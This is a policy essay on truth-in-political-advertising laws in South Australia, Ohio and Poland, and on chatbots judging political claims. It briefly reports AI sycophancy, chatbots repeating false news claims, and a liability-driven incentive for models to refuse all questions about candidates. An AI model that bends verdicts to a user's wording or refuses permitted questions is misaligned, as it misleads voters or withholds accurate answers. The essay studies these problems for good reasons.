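Anyone can ask a chatbot to check a political claim without supplying evidence, filling in a form or having any connection with the election. On the social network X, people can tag its chatbot, Grok, in a reply to someone else's post and ask whether the post is true. Other readers can see the answer, so a user who wants to discredit an opponent has a reason to pick that opponent's post, as a party does when it complains to the commissioner.

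A party can look less honest than it is if its opponents complain more often. Suppose one in five of each party's claims is false, but users ask about 1,000 of the first party's claims and 500 of the second's. An AI judge that is right 85 per cent of the time, on true and false claims alike, will call about 290 of the first party's claims false and 145 of the second's. A reader comparing those totals could conclude that the first party makes false claims twice as often, but the totals differ only because its opponents asked about twice as many claims.

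Dividing by the number of requests corrects that error, but the comparison is still biased if one side's supporters choose their targets more carefully, because they will ask about fewer true claims and obtain a higher rate of "false" verdicts. A fair comparison needs a random sample of each party's advertisements. The commission could not afford to monitor advertising this way. A model makes it fairly cheap, but people would need to check the "false" verdicts, because a random sample is likely to contain many true claims that the model could misjudge.

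The commissioner normally gives one answer to a complaint, but a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question and publish only the reply they wanted. If each answer about a true claim had an independent 15 per cent chance of wrongly calling it false, the chance of at least one such error in five attempts would be about 56 per cent. Repeated answers from the same model are not independent, so the real chance would usually be lower. Still, a screenshot of one answer is poor evidence of what the model generally concludes.

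The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Is it true that ambulance ramping is worse than ever?" leaves the matter open, while "Why is Labor lying about ramping?" assumes that the claim is false and that Labor knows it. Language models tend to agree with what a user appears to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Every complaint to the commissioner is also an accusation, but the advertiser has a chance to respond.

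A tester can measure this by putting the same claim to a model in neutral, hostile and friendly wording and counting how often the verdict changes. The claims should include some with mixed evidence, because a model may keep its verdict on an obvious falsehood but change it on a closer question. The tester also has to keep the evidence the same in each version. If only the hostile user mentions that ramping had almost halved since October, the verdict may change just because the model has been given relevant evidence.

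## Withdrawal, retraction and the shortage of time

A party that wins a complaint under section 113 wants the advertisement withdrawn and wants people who have already seen it to learn that it was wrong. South Australia's electoral commissioner can often arrange the withdrawal, but reaching those people is much harder, especially when the ruling comes in the last days of a campaign.

### From a warning to a new election

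The remedies below run from the mildest to the gravest.

| Remedy in South Australia | Who imposes it | Use at the 2022 state election | Use at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Commissioner | 2 | Occasional |
| Request to stop publishing | Commissioner | 11 | Common |
| Request for a retraction in set words | Commissioner | 9 | Common |
| Order to withdraw or retract | Supreme Court | 0 | None known |
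| Fine of up to $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a body corporate | Criminal court | 0 | A few convictions, mostly in the 1990s |
| Voided election | Court of Disputed Returns | 0 | None under section 113 |

The 2022 counts come from ECSA's *Chapter 6*, which also lists two unspecified "remedies". In practice, the commissioner relies on requests. According to Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising Laws*, Mick Sherry, the commissioner, said he had never asked the Supreme Court for an order and knew of no predecessor who had.

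A retraction ranks above a request to stop publishing because it is a public admission. David Gully, the former deputy commissioner, told Ng that some parties had tried to soften their retractions by attaching a rebuttal that said, in effect, that they still believed the accusation. The commission reprimanded one party for this and told it to put any defence in separate material.

Courts seldom void elections over false advertising, because a petitioner has to show that it affected the result. Jay Weatherill, the former premier, gave the example of a seat with about 20,000 voters and a margin of 150. The petitioner would have to find 76 people who switched from the loser to the winner because of a lie, since without 75 such switches the seat would have been tied. Weatherill suggested that in a close election the party that lied should have to prove that the lie made no difference. But a winner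 could hardly prove that an advertisement had swayed fewer than 76 voters, so under this rule almost any serious breach in a close seat would lead to a new election.

Courts have overturned elections under other laws. Shteyman's *Libs withdraw election ad after 'unusual' intervention* reports that in 1979, before section 113 existed, a court ordered a new election in what is now the seat of Dunstan because of a Liberal advertisement. Phil Woolas lost his British seat in a similar way in 2010.

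### Why parties fear the finding more than the fine

The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of a campaign. Ash van Dijk, Labor's secretary in Canberra, told Ng that a few thousand dollars might be a small price for a major party or a well-funded candidate. Mike Rann, another former South Australian premier, doubted that fines would deter interest groups backed by billionaires.

The publicity hurts more because a finding carries more weight than an opponent's accusation. Weatherill explained that when two parties merely contradict each other, nobody knows what is true. Journalists can use an independent official's ruling to settle the argument, and the winning side can quote it.

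The side that wins a ruling may overstate what the commissioner found. On 15 November 2024, the eve of a by-election in the seat of Black, the commissioner ruled against a Liberal claim that state fees and charges had risen by 30 per cent under Labor. A press release from the Premier of South Australia (2024) said the "independent umpire" had found that the Liberals "lied", though the commissioner does not rule on what an advertiser knew.

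This deterrent depends on when the finding is issued. A finding two weeks before the vote can ruin a day of campaigning, but one issued late on polling day comes too late to affect the campaign. A party that expects to lose a complaint therefore has a reason to delay the finding.

### Where the days go

In 2022 the commission aimed to acknowledge each complaint within two business days and resolve most within five. It missed both targets in most cases. ECSA attributes this to the number and complexity of the complaints. Officials often had to go back to the complainant after hearing from the advertiser. Advertisers then increasingly disputed the wording or placement of retractions, which delayed some by several days.

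The Australia Institute argues that the law is cheap to run because the commission needs only about five staff to handle all election complaints. But in August 2022 Sherry told members of parliament that he had not had enough people for that year's complaints, and that his team of 29 had gone without leave for well over 12 months, according to InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022).

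Weatherill thought parties also delayed on purpose. He recalled that Labor complained about a Liberal claim on electricity prices perhaps two months before an election, that the Liberals kept sending more information and demanding a fair hearing, and that the finding came the day before the vote. He was apparently describing the complaint about the Liberals' 2018 energy plan, and he remembered the delay as slightly longer than it was, because InDaily reported the commissioner's letter three days before polling. Steven Marshall, the Liberal leader, replied that the party would promote the plan "right through to 6 o'clock on Saturday".

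Some of this time was useful. An official who ruled on the energy plan within an hour might have noticed only that it cited real modelling. The advertiser is also entitled to answer before the commissioner publicly calls its material misleading. Sherry shortens the deadline for answering as the vote approaches. A week before polling day, he may give the advertiser until the next morning, and on the day itself he asks for a reply within two hours.

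The 2024 Dunstan by-election shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. Labor complained roughly a week before polling day, according to its state secretary, Aemon Bourke. On the Friday afternoon the commission posted a message on X asking the Liberal Party to get in touch. The premier took this to mean that officials could not get a response, while the Liberal leader said the party was "pretty easy to get in touch with". The Liberals withdrew the "GP patient tax" post in the last hour of voting on Saturday, after many people had already voted.

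In Canberra that October, Independents for Canberra waited more than three weeks for a ruling on a Labor advertisement. Labor had said that the Liberals always needed an independent to form a government, so a vote for an independent put access to abortion at risk. Leigh Cox, the independents' campaign director, objected that the Liberals had first taken office with a minor party's help. The commissioner rejected the complaint a day or two before polling, reasoning that voters could regard a minor party as much the same as an independent.

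A faster decision would have given Cox time to challenge the commissioner's reasoning, which he said he would have done, or to plan a public reply. It would not have taken the advertisement off the air, because the commissioner found no breach. People asked one of the independent candidates about abortion for weeks after the campaign.

Party officials disagree about how delayed rulings affect when parties run misleading advertisements. Nick Tyrrell, president of the Canberra Liberals, expects parties to save them for the last week, when the commissioner cannot respond in time. Bourke thinks early voting encourages parties to release a difficult message sooner, because many people will have voted before any ruling. On both accounts, a party gains most when people see the advertisement before voting and learn of the ruling afterwards.

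### Corrections in the wrong place

Labor's Canberra advertisement misquoting Leanne Castley had run on prime-time television during the Australian Football League's grand final, while its retraction appeared on social media. Tyrrell, whose party had made the complaint, told Ng that perhaps a few hundred people would see such a retraction, and that in Labor's place he would have considered the advertisement a win. Tyrrell was a political rival and his figure was a guess, but the advertisement must have reached far more people than the retraction.

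Tyrrell wants advertisers to report what they spent on an ad and how many people it reached, and then to give the retraction comparable spending and reach. Newspapers that follow Australia's press code must already give corrections similar prominence to the original. But the commissioner's order in the Castley case was reported only the day before polling, when there was no broadcast comparable to the grand final left in which to buy airtime for a retraction.

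A blackout on broadcast election advertising, which runs from the end of the Wednesday before polling day until the polls close, makes retraction harder. The South Australian commission complained in 2014 that the blackout also covers corrections. The rule is meant to give voters a few quiet days, but it means that a party that broadcasts a false claim on Wednesday cannot lawfully broadcast a retraction on Thursday.

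Online, an advertiser can comply with a request to publish a retraction and still hide it. Sam Hooper, the Liberal volunteer and lawyer, described parties posting a retraction late at night and then quickly adding new posts to bury it. He also asked whether a party that paid $1,000 to promote a false post should have to pay $1,000 to promote the correction. That seems a reasonable starting point, although equal spending might not reach the same people.

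A correction can also come from someone other than the advertiser. If the commissioner could publish one directly, an uncooperative party could not delay it by arguing over the wording. Platforms can also attach a notice to the original post, which reaches everyone who sees the post later. In 2022 the commission reported some content to a social media platform, which flagged it as inaccurate. But an interviewee told The New Daily (2022) that the damage "is done in hours now, not days", and a flag added later does not reach people who saw the post only in those hours.

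### Labor's refusal in 2022

Bourke told Ng that in 2022 the commissioner asked Labor to withdraw a statement as misleading. Labor replied by letter that it disagreed with the commissioner's interpretation, and it refused to change the advertisement. The commissioner did not pursue the matter. Separately, an unnamed party official described a party that had refused to retract after detailed advice from a King's Counsel (a senior barrister). The official did not name the party or the year, but both accounts describe the refusal as more or less unprecedented, so they probably concern the same event.

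Which claim Labor refused to withdraw is less clear. The obvious candidate is the advertisement in which an ambulance officer said that ramping was "worse than ever", but its dates don't match Bourke's account. The commissioner ordered Labor to withdraw it on the Thursday night before Saturday's vote, according to InDaily's *Barbs fly as leaders make their final poll pitch* (2022), whereas Bourke remembered a request one week before polling day. He also remembered that the statement had been public for at least eight weeks, but the advertisement first aired on 28 February, less than three weeks before the vote.

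The press reports do not fit a refusal either. InDaily described the advertisement as "pulled", and The New Daily wrote that Labor was eventually forced to retract it. Bourke may have meant another claim, or he may have misremembered the dates, since Reggie Martin was still Labor's secretary during that campaign. The evidence supports naming Labor as the party that refused, but it does not show that the refusal concerned the ramping advertisement.

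Martin defended the ramping advertisement by saying that when it first aired, no figures were available for the hours lost to ramping in 2022. If that was true, it might have helped Labor argue a defence of reasonable mistake in a prosecution. But it was a poor reason to keep broadcasting the claim after the commissioner had pointed to the health department's figures.

Parties had also resisted before 2022. Weatherill said that Labor's opponents had "thumbed their noses" at findings because they had been advised that nothing much could happen to them. Sherry, by contrast, told Ng that parties generally comply once he has decided.

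A party that refuses the commissioner's request a week before the vote takes a fairly small risk, because the commissioner would have to go to the Supreme Court to enforce it while also running the election. In August 2022, five months after Labor won the election, Sherry was still considering whether to refer the ramping advertisement and several other matters for prosecution. He eventually referred none of them.

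### A court with 24 hours

Poland has tried the opposite approach. Under the local election law in force in 2006, a candidate who objected to false information in campaign material could go straight to a regional court, which had 24 hours to decide. The losing side then had 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court had another 24 hours to give a final ruling. The judges could ban the material and order a correction, an apology and a payment to charity.

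A candidate named Brzeziński went through this procedure during the 2006 campaign, after publishing a booklet that criticised how local officials ran the municipality. The courts ruled that the booklet contained untrue information. They stopped him from distributing it and ordered him to correct it, apologise and pay money to a charity.

In *Brzeziński v Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may act quickly against false claims about candidates, because a correction after the vote comes too late to protect the debate. But it held that Poland had violated Brzeziński's freedom of expression. The Polish courts had been quick to treat his remarks as lies, without properly weighing whether they had some factual basis or fell within the exaggeration acceptable in local politics. The European Court also thought the combined penalties could discourage other candidates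 from speaking.

The Polish procedure gave complainants a binding decision during the campaign, which Labor lacked in Dunstan, but the reasoning was weaker as a result. Brzeziński had to obey the order at once, and the ruling in his favour came almost 13 years after the election.

The deadline was only one cause. Judges can recognise an exaggeration in a day, and some South Australian complaints can be settled by comparing an advertisement with a transcript. Others depend on modelling, or on records that one side holds. John Rau, a former state attorney-general, worried that the commissioner already has to act as judge and jury within days "on inadequate evidence, with highly agitated people yelling at them". A fixed deadline is safer if the official can also report that there is not yet enough evidence for a verdict.

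Josh Teague, a South Australian member of parliament, suggested the milder step of telling voters early that a claim is in dispute and letting each side give its view. This would help people who vote before the ruling. But unless the notice included the advertiser's answer, it could also reward weak complaints, as Ohio's preliminary findings did.

### When the answer takes seconds

A chatbot could have answered a question about the Liberals' "GP patient tax" post on the day it appeared, before most people had voted. It also doesn't need the advertiser's cooperation. Its weaknesses lie in the information it has at that moment and in what happens to the answer later.

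A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date. To judge a claim about anything later, it has to search for newer material and give that priority over its training data. Ramping had just reached a record by November 2021, so a model whose training data ended that month might have confirmed in March 2022 that ramping was "worse than ever", even though the February figures showed that it no longer was.

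In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a large test of this kind of failure. In May and June, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of about 3,000 answers, most often with sources. About 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. ChatGPT, for example, said Francis was still pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

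The accuracy figure is more relevant here, because an answer with a missing or wrong source can still reach the right verdict. The broadcasters also have an interest in how these products use their journalism. The companies have since replaced the models, so the percentages describe the chatbots of mid-2025 rather than the ones voters use now.

Searching the web brings a different risk, because the newest pages may be wrong. In August 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, on false claims then circulating in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 35 per cent of answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard wrote some of the prompts to elicit the false claim, so ordinary users would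 probably see fewer errors. The change still suggests that when chatbots stopped declining questions about recent events, many of the new answers were wrong.

In the first hours after the French hospital incident, a search might have found several news sites repeating the interior minister's claim of an attack. A model that counted these reports as separate confirmations would have been misled, because they all relied on the minister. A better answer would have been that the minister had claimed there was an attack, and that the model had not yet found an independent account.

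This kind of abstention is appropriate only briefly. Within days, witnesses had contradicted the minister, and a model that still called the matter unclear would have been too cautious. Because a test held on a single day would miss a slow correction, testers could ask the same question every few hours after an event and record how long a model takes to drop an early error.

A wrong answer is also hard to retract. The commissioner can make a party post its retraction on the account that carried the original claim, where at least some of the same people will see it. A chatbot gives its answers to users in private conversations, and most of those users will never ask again. Even if the model gives the right answer by the next morning, people who asked the night before still have the wrong one, and some may have relied on it when they voted.

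The company could add a correction to each affected conversation, but it would have to keep a searchable record of which users had asked about which political claims. Many people would reasonably dislike that. Letting users choose to receive updates on a particular answer would be less intrusive. On a platform, where the answer is public, the company can correct the post and notify people who replied to it or shared it.

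None of this appears in a screenshot, so a model should put the date of its evidence in the same sentence as the verdict, for example "According to figures up to February 2022, ramping has fallen since October." Someone who sees the screenshot a month later can then tell how old the evidence is.

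## Why American courts struck down false-statement laws

American courts object to the government judging the truth of campaign claims at all. This objection is more basic than complaints about slow rulings and badly placed retractions, which better procedures might fix. The courts explained it most fully in a case that ran from 2010 to 2016 and ended Ohio's false-statement law.

### A billboard in Cincinnati

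Steve Driehaus, an anti-abortion Democrat from Cincinnati, was in his first term in Congress when the House of Representatives voted on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, on 21 March 2010. Driehaus had insisted that he would not vote for the bill without the Stupak-Pitts Amendment. The amendment would have barred federal money from paying for abortions, or for any part of a health plan that covered them, except after rape or incest or when the mother's life was in danger. Driehaus voted for the final bill even though it left the amendment out. Three days later, Obama issued an executive order reaffirming the existing limits on federal funding. He needed that gesture to win over Driehaus and other anti-abortion Democrats, according to PolitiFact's *John Boehner, GOP claims that federal taxpayers will fund Pennsylvania abortions*.

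That autumn the Susan B. Anthony List, a national anti-abortion group, bought billboard space for the message "Shame on Steve Driehaus! Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." The advertising company refused to display it after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Constitutionality of Proscriptions on False Statements About Candidates* (2023).

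Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission on 4 October. A three-member panel found probable cause on 14 October, less than three weeks before the election, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the List in court. The vote was two to one. Driehaus then sought documents, including the List's communications with party committees and members of Congress, and testimony from three of its officials.

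The List sued in federal court on 18 October to have the law struck down. The two sides agreed to postpone the full commission's hearing until after the election, which Driehaus lost. He then withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the claim was false.

### The case for and against the claim

Driehaus could point out that the Act contains no appropriation for elective abortions. PolitiFact, checking a similar attack on another Democrat, explained that anyone who chose a health plan that covered abortion also had to pay $1 a month into a separate fund for those services. Obama's order was supposed to keep that money separate from federal funds.

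The List could answer that federal subsidies would still help people buy plans that covered abortion, and that the Stupak-Pitts Amendment would have prevented this. An executive order cannot change a statute, and a later president can withdraw the order. The Bioethics Defense Fund (2016), an anti-abortion legal group, argued in a court brief that the Act authorised direct federal funding of abortion as well as the subsidies. Driehaus had himself opposed the bill over abortion funding before voting for it.

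Much of this dispute is about what "taxpayer-funded" means. People who treat money as interchangeable will say that a subsidy for the rest of a plan also helps pay for its abortion coverage, while those who trace each dollar will say that the customer pays for that coverage. The argument about direct funding is different because a lawyer could try to settle it by reading the Act.

Judges also gave conflicting answers. In August 2011, federal district judge Timothy Black wrote that the Act did not provide for taxpayer-funded abortion and that this was "a fact, and it is clear on its face" (Baker, 2011, *Court*). The List had argued that its claim was an opinion, but Black rejected this because the List had itself called the claim a "fact".

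Black was ruling on a defamation claim that Driehaus brought against the List. The appeals court rejected that claim in March 2015, in a judgment that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Former Rep. Steve Driehaus loses libel lawsuit* reproduces at length. Under Ohio defamation law, a statement is not false if it has some truth in it or is open to different interpretations. The judges thought the List's statement met that low threshold, and cited Driehaus's change of position as evidence. They also found nothing to suggest that the List doubted what it said.

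His change of position is weak evidence about what the Act does, since a promised executive order might reasonably have satisfied him. But it does show that people could disagree in good faith. The judges expressly left the larger question unresolved, so a chatbot should not cite their ruling as proof that the Act funded abortion. A fair short answer would be that Driehaus voted for a law that did not expressly fund elective abortion but let federal subsidies go towards plans covering it, with a separate payment for the abortion coverage. The chatbot could then explain the dispute over direct funding to users who want more detail.

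### Getting into court

The List's challenge to the law nearly failed because Driehaus had withdrawn the complaint. Federal courts rule on whether a law is valid only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury, and the dispute is ripe, meaning it does not depend on events that may never happen. In 2011 Black held that the List no longer faced any proceedings and that its fears about future ones were speculative. The appeals court agreed in 2013 that the case was not ripe.

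The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the challengers could sue before anyone enforced the law against them again because they had described specific statements they planned to make, the law arguably prohibited those statements, and the List had already faced a complaint. The List planned to make the same accusation against Marcy Kaptur, another Ohio Democrat who had voted for the Act, and could sue without conceding that the accusation was false.

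The Supreme Court accepted that the Susan B. Anthony List faced a real hardship under Ohio's law, because it had to keep quiet or risk costly commission proceedings and prosecution. The justices treated the proceedings as a burden in themselves, even if the commission eventually cleared the speaker. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

### How a preliminary finding punished the speaker

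A finding of probable cause carried no fine, but speakers still experienced it as a penalty. According to the attorney general's brief, which the Supreme Court quoted, many voters took the finding as the state's final judgment on whether the speaker was honest, and the complainant could advertise it before any court had reviewed it.

Even when the full commission found a violation, its records sometimes listed that finding as the "penalty", according to DeWine. Speakers who challenged such findings in court could wait years for a reversal. In one case the appeals court ruled nearly two years after the election, and in another it took two years and eleven months. In both, the judges held that the commission had not proved actual malice.

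Requiring proof of what a speaker knew was supposed to protect speakers, but it also gave complainants a reason to demand private documents. Driehaus, for example, could ask for the List's emails and strategy discussions. Black thought such demands would discourage people from speaking, especially in the last days of a campaign. South Australia's commissioner and a model that judges only accuracy avoid this problem because neither needs evidence of what the speaker believed.

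### From a false medal to strict scrutiny

Once the case could proceed, Black struck down the law in September 2014, and the state appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. That court had upheld an earlier version of the law in 1991, reasoning that knowing or reckless falsehoods about politics deserve no constitutional protection. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, Chief Judge Cole (2016) gave two reasons for departing from that ruling: under the earlier version, the commission had finished investigating before it made any finding, and the Supreme Court had decided *United States v. Alvarez* in 2012.

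Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the Act, refusing to treat false statements as automatically outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Earlier cases had allowed penalties for some falsehoods because they also caused a recognised harm, such as a damaged reputation or a loss through fraud. Justice Breyer, who wrote separately, warned that a broad power to prosecute falsehood alone "provides a weapon to a government" that may use it selectively against unpopular people.

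*Alvarez* does not settle the election cases by itself. A boast about a medal may harm nobody in particular, whereas a false accusation can make a candidate lose and lead voters to elect someone they did not want. But anyone can check who holds a medal. Black noted that Ohio's commission faced far more complicated questions, so it was more likely to punish someone for telling the truth.

Cole then applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding American test, because the law restricted political speech and singled out one subject, statements about candidates. Under this test, courts presume a law is invalid unless the government proves that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary. Ohio's lawyers argued for a more lenient test and did not answer the arguments for strict scrutiny.

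Cole accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections, so the outcome depended on the tailoring. He found five defects:

- **Timing:** The commission could leave some complaints pending for six months, and even an urgent complaint might not reach a final decision before the vote. A finding after the election did nothing to protect that election.
- **No screening:** The commission had to hold a hearing on a frivolous complaint, or on one that objected only to an opinion. A speaker could recover legal fees for a frivolous complaint only later.
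- **No materiality requirement:** On its face, the law applied to a lie about a candidate's shoe size as much as to one about an important vote.
- **Reach to intermediaries:** The law covered anyone who distributed a false statement, including a company that merely put up a billboard.
- **Poor fit:** A preliminary finding could damage a campaign that had broken no law. Meanwhile a campaign that had lied might face no timely penalty, and the law did little for the candidate it had lied about.

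The judges affirmed Black's ruling in February 2016. That July the parties agreed on an award of $1.3 million for the challengers' legal fees.

### Other states

Some of the five defects look easy to fix. A legislature could add a materiality test, exempt billboard companies and let officials dismiss weak complaints. But other rulings suggest that courts would have struck down Ohio's law even with these changes.

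Minnesota's law let officials dismiss a complaint on a first reading, before any probable-cause hearing. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still struck it down in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), writing that "no amount of narrow tailoring succeeds". Washington's law required actual malice, but the state's supreme court struck it down in *Rickert v. State Public Disclosure Commission* (2007), five years before *Alvarez*, because the law did not also require the statement to be defamatory. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected a law similar to Ohio's in *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015).

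Later courts have ruled similarly. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), a federal appeals court found that a North Carolina law against false "derogatory reports" about candidates was probably unconstitutional. In August 2025, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a California law against materially deceptive election content, which legislators had aimed at deepfakes. Candidates can still sue for defamation after these rulings, but as Driehaus found, such cases are slow and hard to win.

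Judge Black gave the broadest version of the argument in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Ohio Elections Commission* (2014), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. He wrote that voters should decide what is true in politics, because a government with the power to decide might persecute its critics. The usual American remedy for a false claim is counterspeech, in which opponents answer with a true one. Black admitted that this might not always expose a lie. It is least likely to work against an attack in the last days of a campaign, but Ohio's commission could not issue a final decision in time either.

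### The Australian answer

In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), the case about Labor's schools advertisement, the Supreme Court of South Australia based its reasoning on voters' interests. Justice Lander held that voters have a fundamental right to be widely informed and not to be led "by deceit or misrepresentation". Section 113 restricted political speech, but only to protect that right, and he thought it went no further than necessary. Justice Olsson called it "manifestly proportionate" to its purpose. As early as 1912, Justice Isaacs of the High Court had written that Parliament could guard voters against fraudulent misrepresentation and that it would "shock the conscience to deny it".

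This is a serious reply to Black, because leaving the decision to voters does little to protect them if the only account they have is false. His fear of persecution is also serious, but the risk depends partly on the penalties officials can impose. Ohio could imprison people for up to six months, while the South Australian offence carries only a fine. Section 113's materiality test, its defence for publishers and the commissioner's screening of complaints also address three of the five defects Cole identified, but not the one about timing.

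South Australia's experience gives some support to Lander's view. The people interviewed for the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report 4* (2024) agreed that the law had not discouraged free speech. But they were mostly politicians, party officials and others who work on elections, not ordinary people posting about a candidate. One party also destroyed printed material over a word or sentence because it feared a finding against it, which is some evidence against their view.

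*Cameron* now carries less authority. A state court decided it only three years after the High Court first recognised the implied freedom of political communication, and the High Court has since changed the test twice, according to Pender. He thinks section 113 would probably survive, but his view depends on the proportionality test, which most of the judges favoured when he wrote in 2022. A challenger would have a better chance under "calibrated scrutiny", in which judges demand a stronger justification for heavier restrictions.

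Pender also describes how a challenger might argue that a narrower law would work just as well. Parliament could limit the ban to the campaign period, or replace "inaccurate" with "untrue", which might exclude statements that are only partly wrong. The federal law that Parliament repealed in 1984 is a possible model. As Pender quotes it, the law covered only statements that were both untrue and likely to mislead, whereas the foundation's summary says either was enough. If his quotation is correct, the objection that the law banned accurate statements was mistaken.

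The High Court's membership has changed since Pender wrote. *Babet v Commonwealth* in 2025 was its first implied-freedom decision under Chief Justice Gageler, who had earlier preferred calibrated scrutiny. March reports in *(Don't) Read Between the Lines* that the judges unanimously rejected the challenge, which was to a party-registration provision of the federal electoral law. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat section 113.

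### Which objections apply to a company's model

The American rulings limit governments. They do not stop a private company from building a chatbot that calls a senator's claim false, and a fact-check is a form of the counterspeech that Black recommended. But he imagined voters hearing both an accusation and a reply before deciding. Someone who asks only one chatbot gets only its account of both sides, so the model should present the speaker's best case and link to it.

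A company cannot imprison anyone or force the Susan B. Anthony List to hand over its emails, so the most serious objections to Ohio's law do not apply to companies. But a platform's public label can still damage a speaker as a probable-cause finding did under that law. A private answer to one user does less damage, unless many users ask about the same claim and get the same wrong answer.

The missing materiality test and the poor fit are faults of judgment that a model can also have. It can reject a claim over a trivial detail, call true claims false and miss false ones. Its designer can measure these errors, but Ohio's commission had no practical way to measure its own.

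Unlike the commission, which was often too slow, a model can answer too soon, and its first answer may deserve no more confidence than a finding of probable cause.

Ohio's failure to screen complaints matters mainly because the state made speakers defend themselves against them. When someone asks a chatbot about a claim by the Susan B. Anthony List, the group does not have to respond, so the chatbot does not need to turn away weak or hostile questions. A platform needs to screen complaints only if it labels posts before checking them or makes authors appeal to remove a label.

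The problem with intermediaries depends on state power, so it would return if a legislature made AI companies liable for false statements about candidates. The billboard company had little reason to risk a lawsuit over one customer's message, and an AI company would have even less reason to risk one over a free answer. Its safest course would be to make its model refuse questions about candidates, which would deprive voters of accurate answers as well as false ones.

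### When the government is the customer

Governments can also influence models by deciding which ones to buy. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

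In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Under the order, a vendor that breaks them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results.

The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and it states that the government should be hesitant to do so. A government has to choose its own tools, and it is reasonable to require accurate answers from them. American courts also give it more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make health organisations adopt an official policy against prostitution in order to receive money for fighting HIV, because the condition controlled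 what they said outside the funded work. By the same reasoning, an agency could set terms for the model it buys but would have trouble dictating the answers the vendor's public chatbot gives.

In practice the two are hard to separate. A company that sells one model to both markets may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. The company could also lose private customers if an official finding said the model was biased, much as a candidate could lose votes after a finding of probable cause.

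The second principle also requires an official to decide what counts as partisan. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which the administration opposes, and the order gives no comparable example from the administration's own side. The four justices behind the main opinion in *Alvarez* had a similar fear when they objected to the government compiling a list of subjects on which false statements are punishable. The order does not punish speakers, but it lets whichever administration is in office choose which errors a vendor should worry about most.

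The claim about Driehaus shows how this could affect an answer. Suppose an agency's staff ask a model whether the Affordable Care Act pays for abortions. A fair answer would explain the subsidies and separate payments, and it would be the same under any president. But one administration may find that answer evasive for not saying yes, and the next for not saying no. A vendor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to adjust the answer each time, even though the 2010 Act's text and the vote on it have not changed. The agency could reduce that pressure by publishing its test questions and grading standard before it signs the contract, and by keeping both when the administration changes.

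## How accurately language models judge political claims

An agency that publishes its test questions in advance still needs an answer key. Most researchers who have tested language models on political claims used ratings from professional fact-checkers as the correct answers. The ratings usually came from PolitiFact, an American organisation whose journalists rate claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The scores measure how often a model gives the same rating as the journalists, so they only approximate how often it is right.

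### Fifteen models and one fact-checker

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model saw the claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not Enough Information".

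The team scored the answers using macro F1, on which 1 is perfect. For a rating such as "Half true", it combines the share of the model's "Half true" verdicts that matched PolitiFact's with the share of PolitiFact's "Half true" claims that the model also rated "Half true". The final score averages the six ratings equally, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common rating.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on their training. Models that reason step by step before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one scored lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. It did not help Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page.

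Models scored highest when they were given evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which a separate model summarised PolitiFact's articles and each tested model received the summaries that best matched the claim. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

DeVerna and colleagues concluded that the models mainly lacked the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the six supplied 98 per cent of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the rating. This is useful in a campaign, because politicians repeat claims that someone has already checked, but it would not have helped a voter who asked about the "GP patient tax" post on the day it appeared.

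The web search results raise the same doubt, because the search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its answers. Quelle and Bovet (2023) avoided this problem in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims. They let the models search Google but removed PolitiFact's pages from the results. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 86 per cent depending on the rating.

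### Near misses and remembered verdicts

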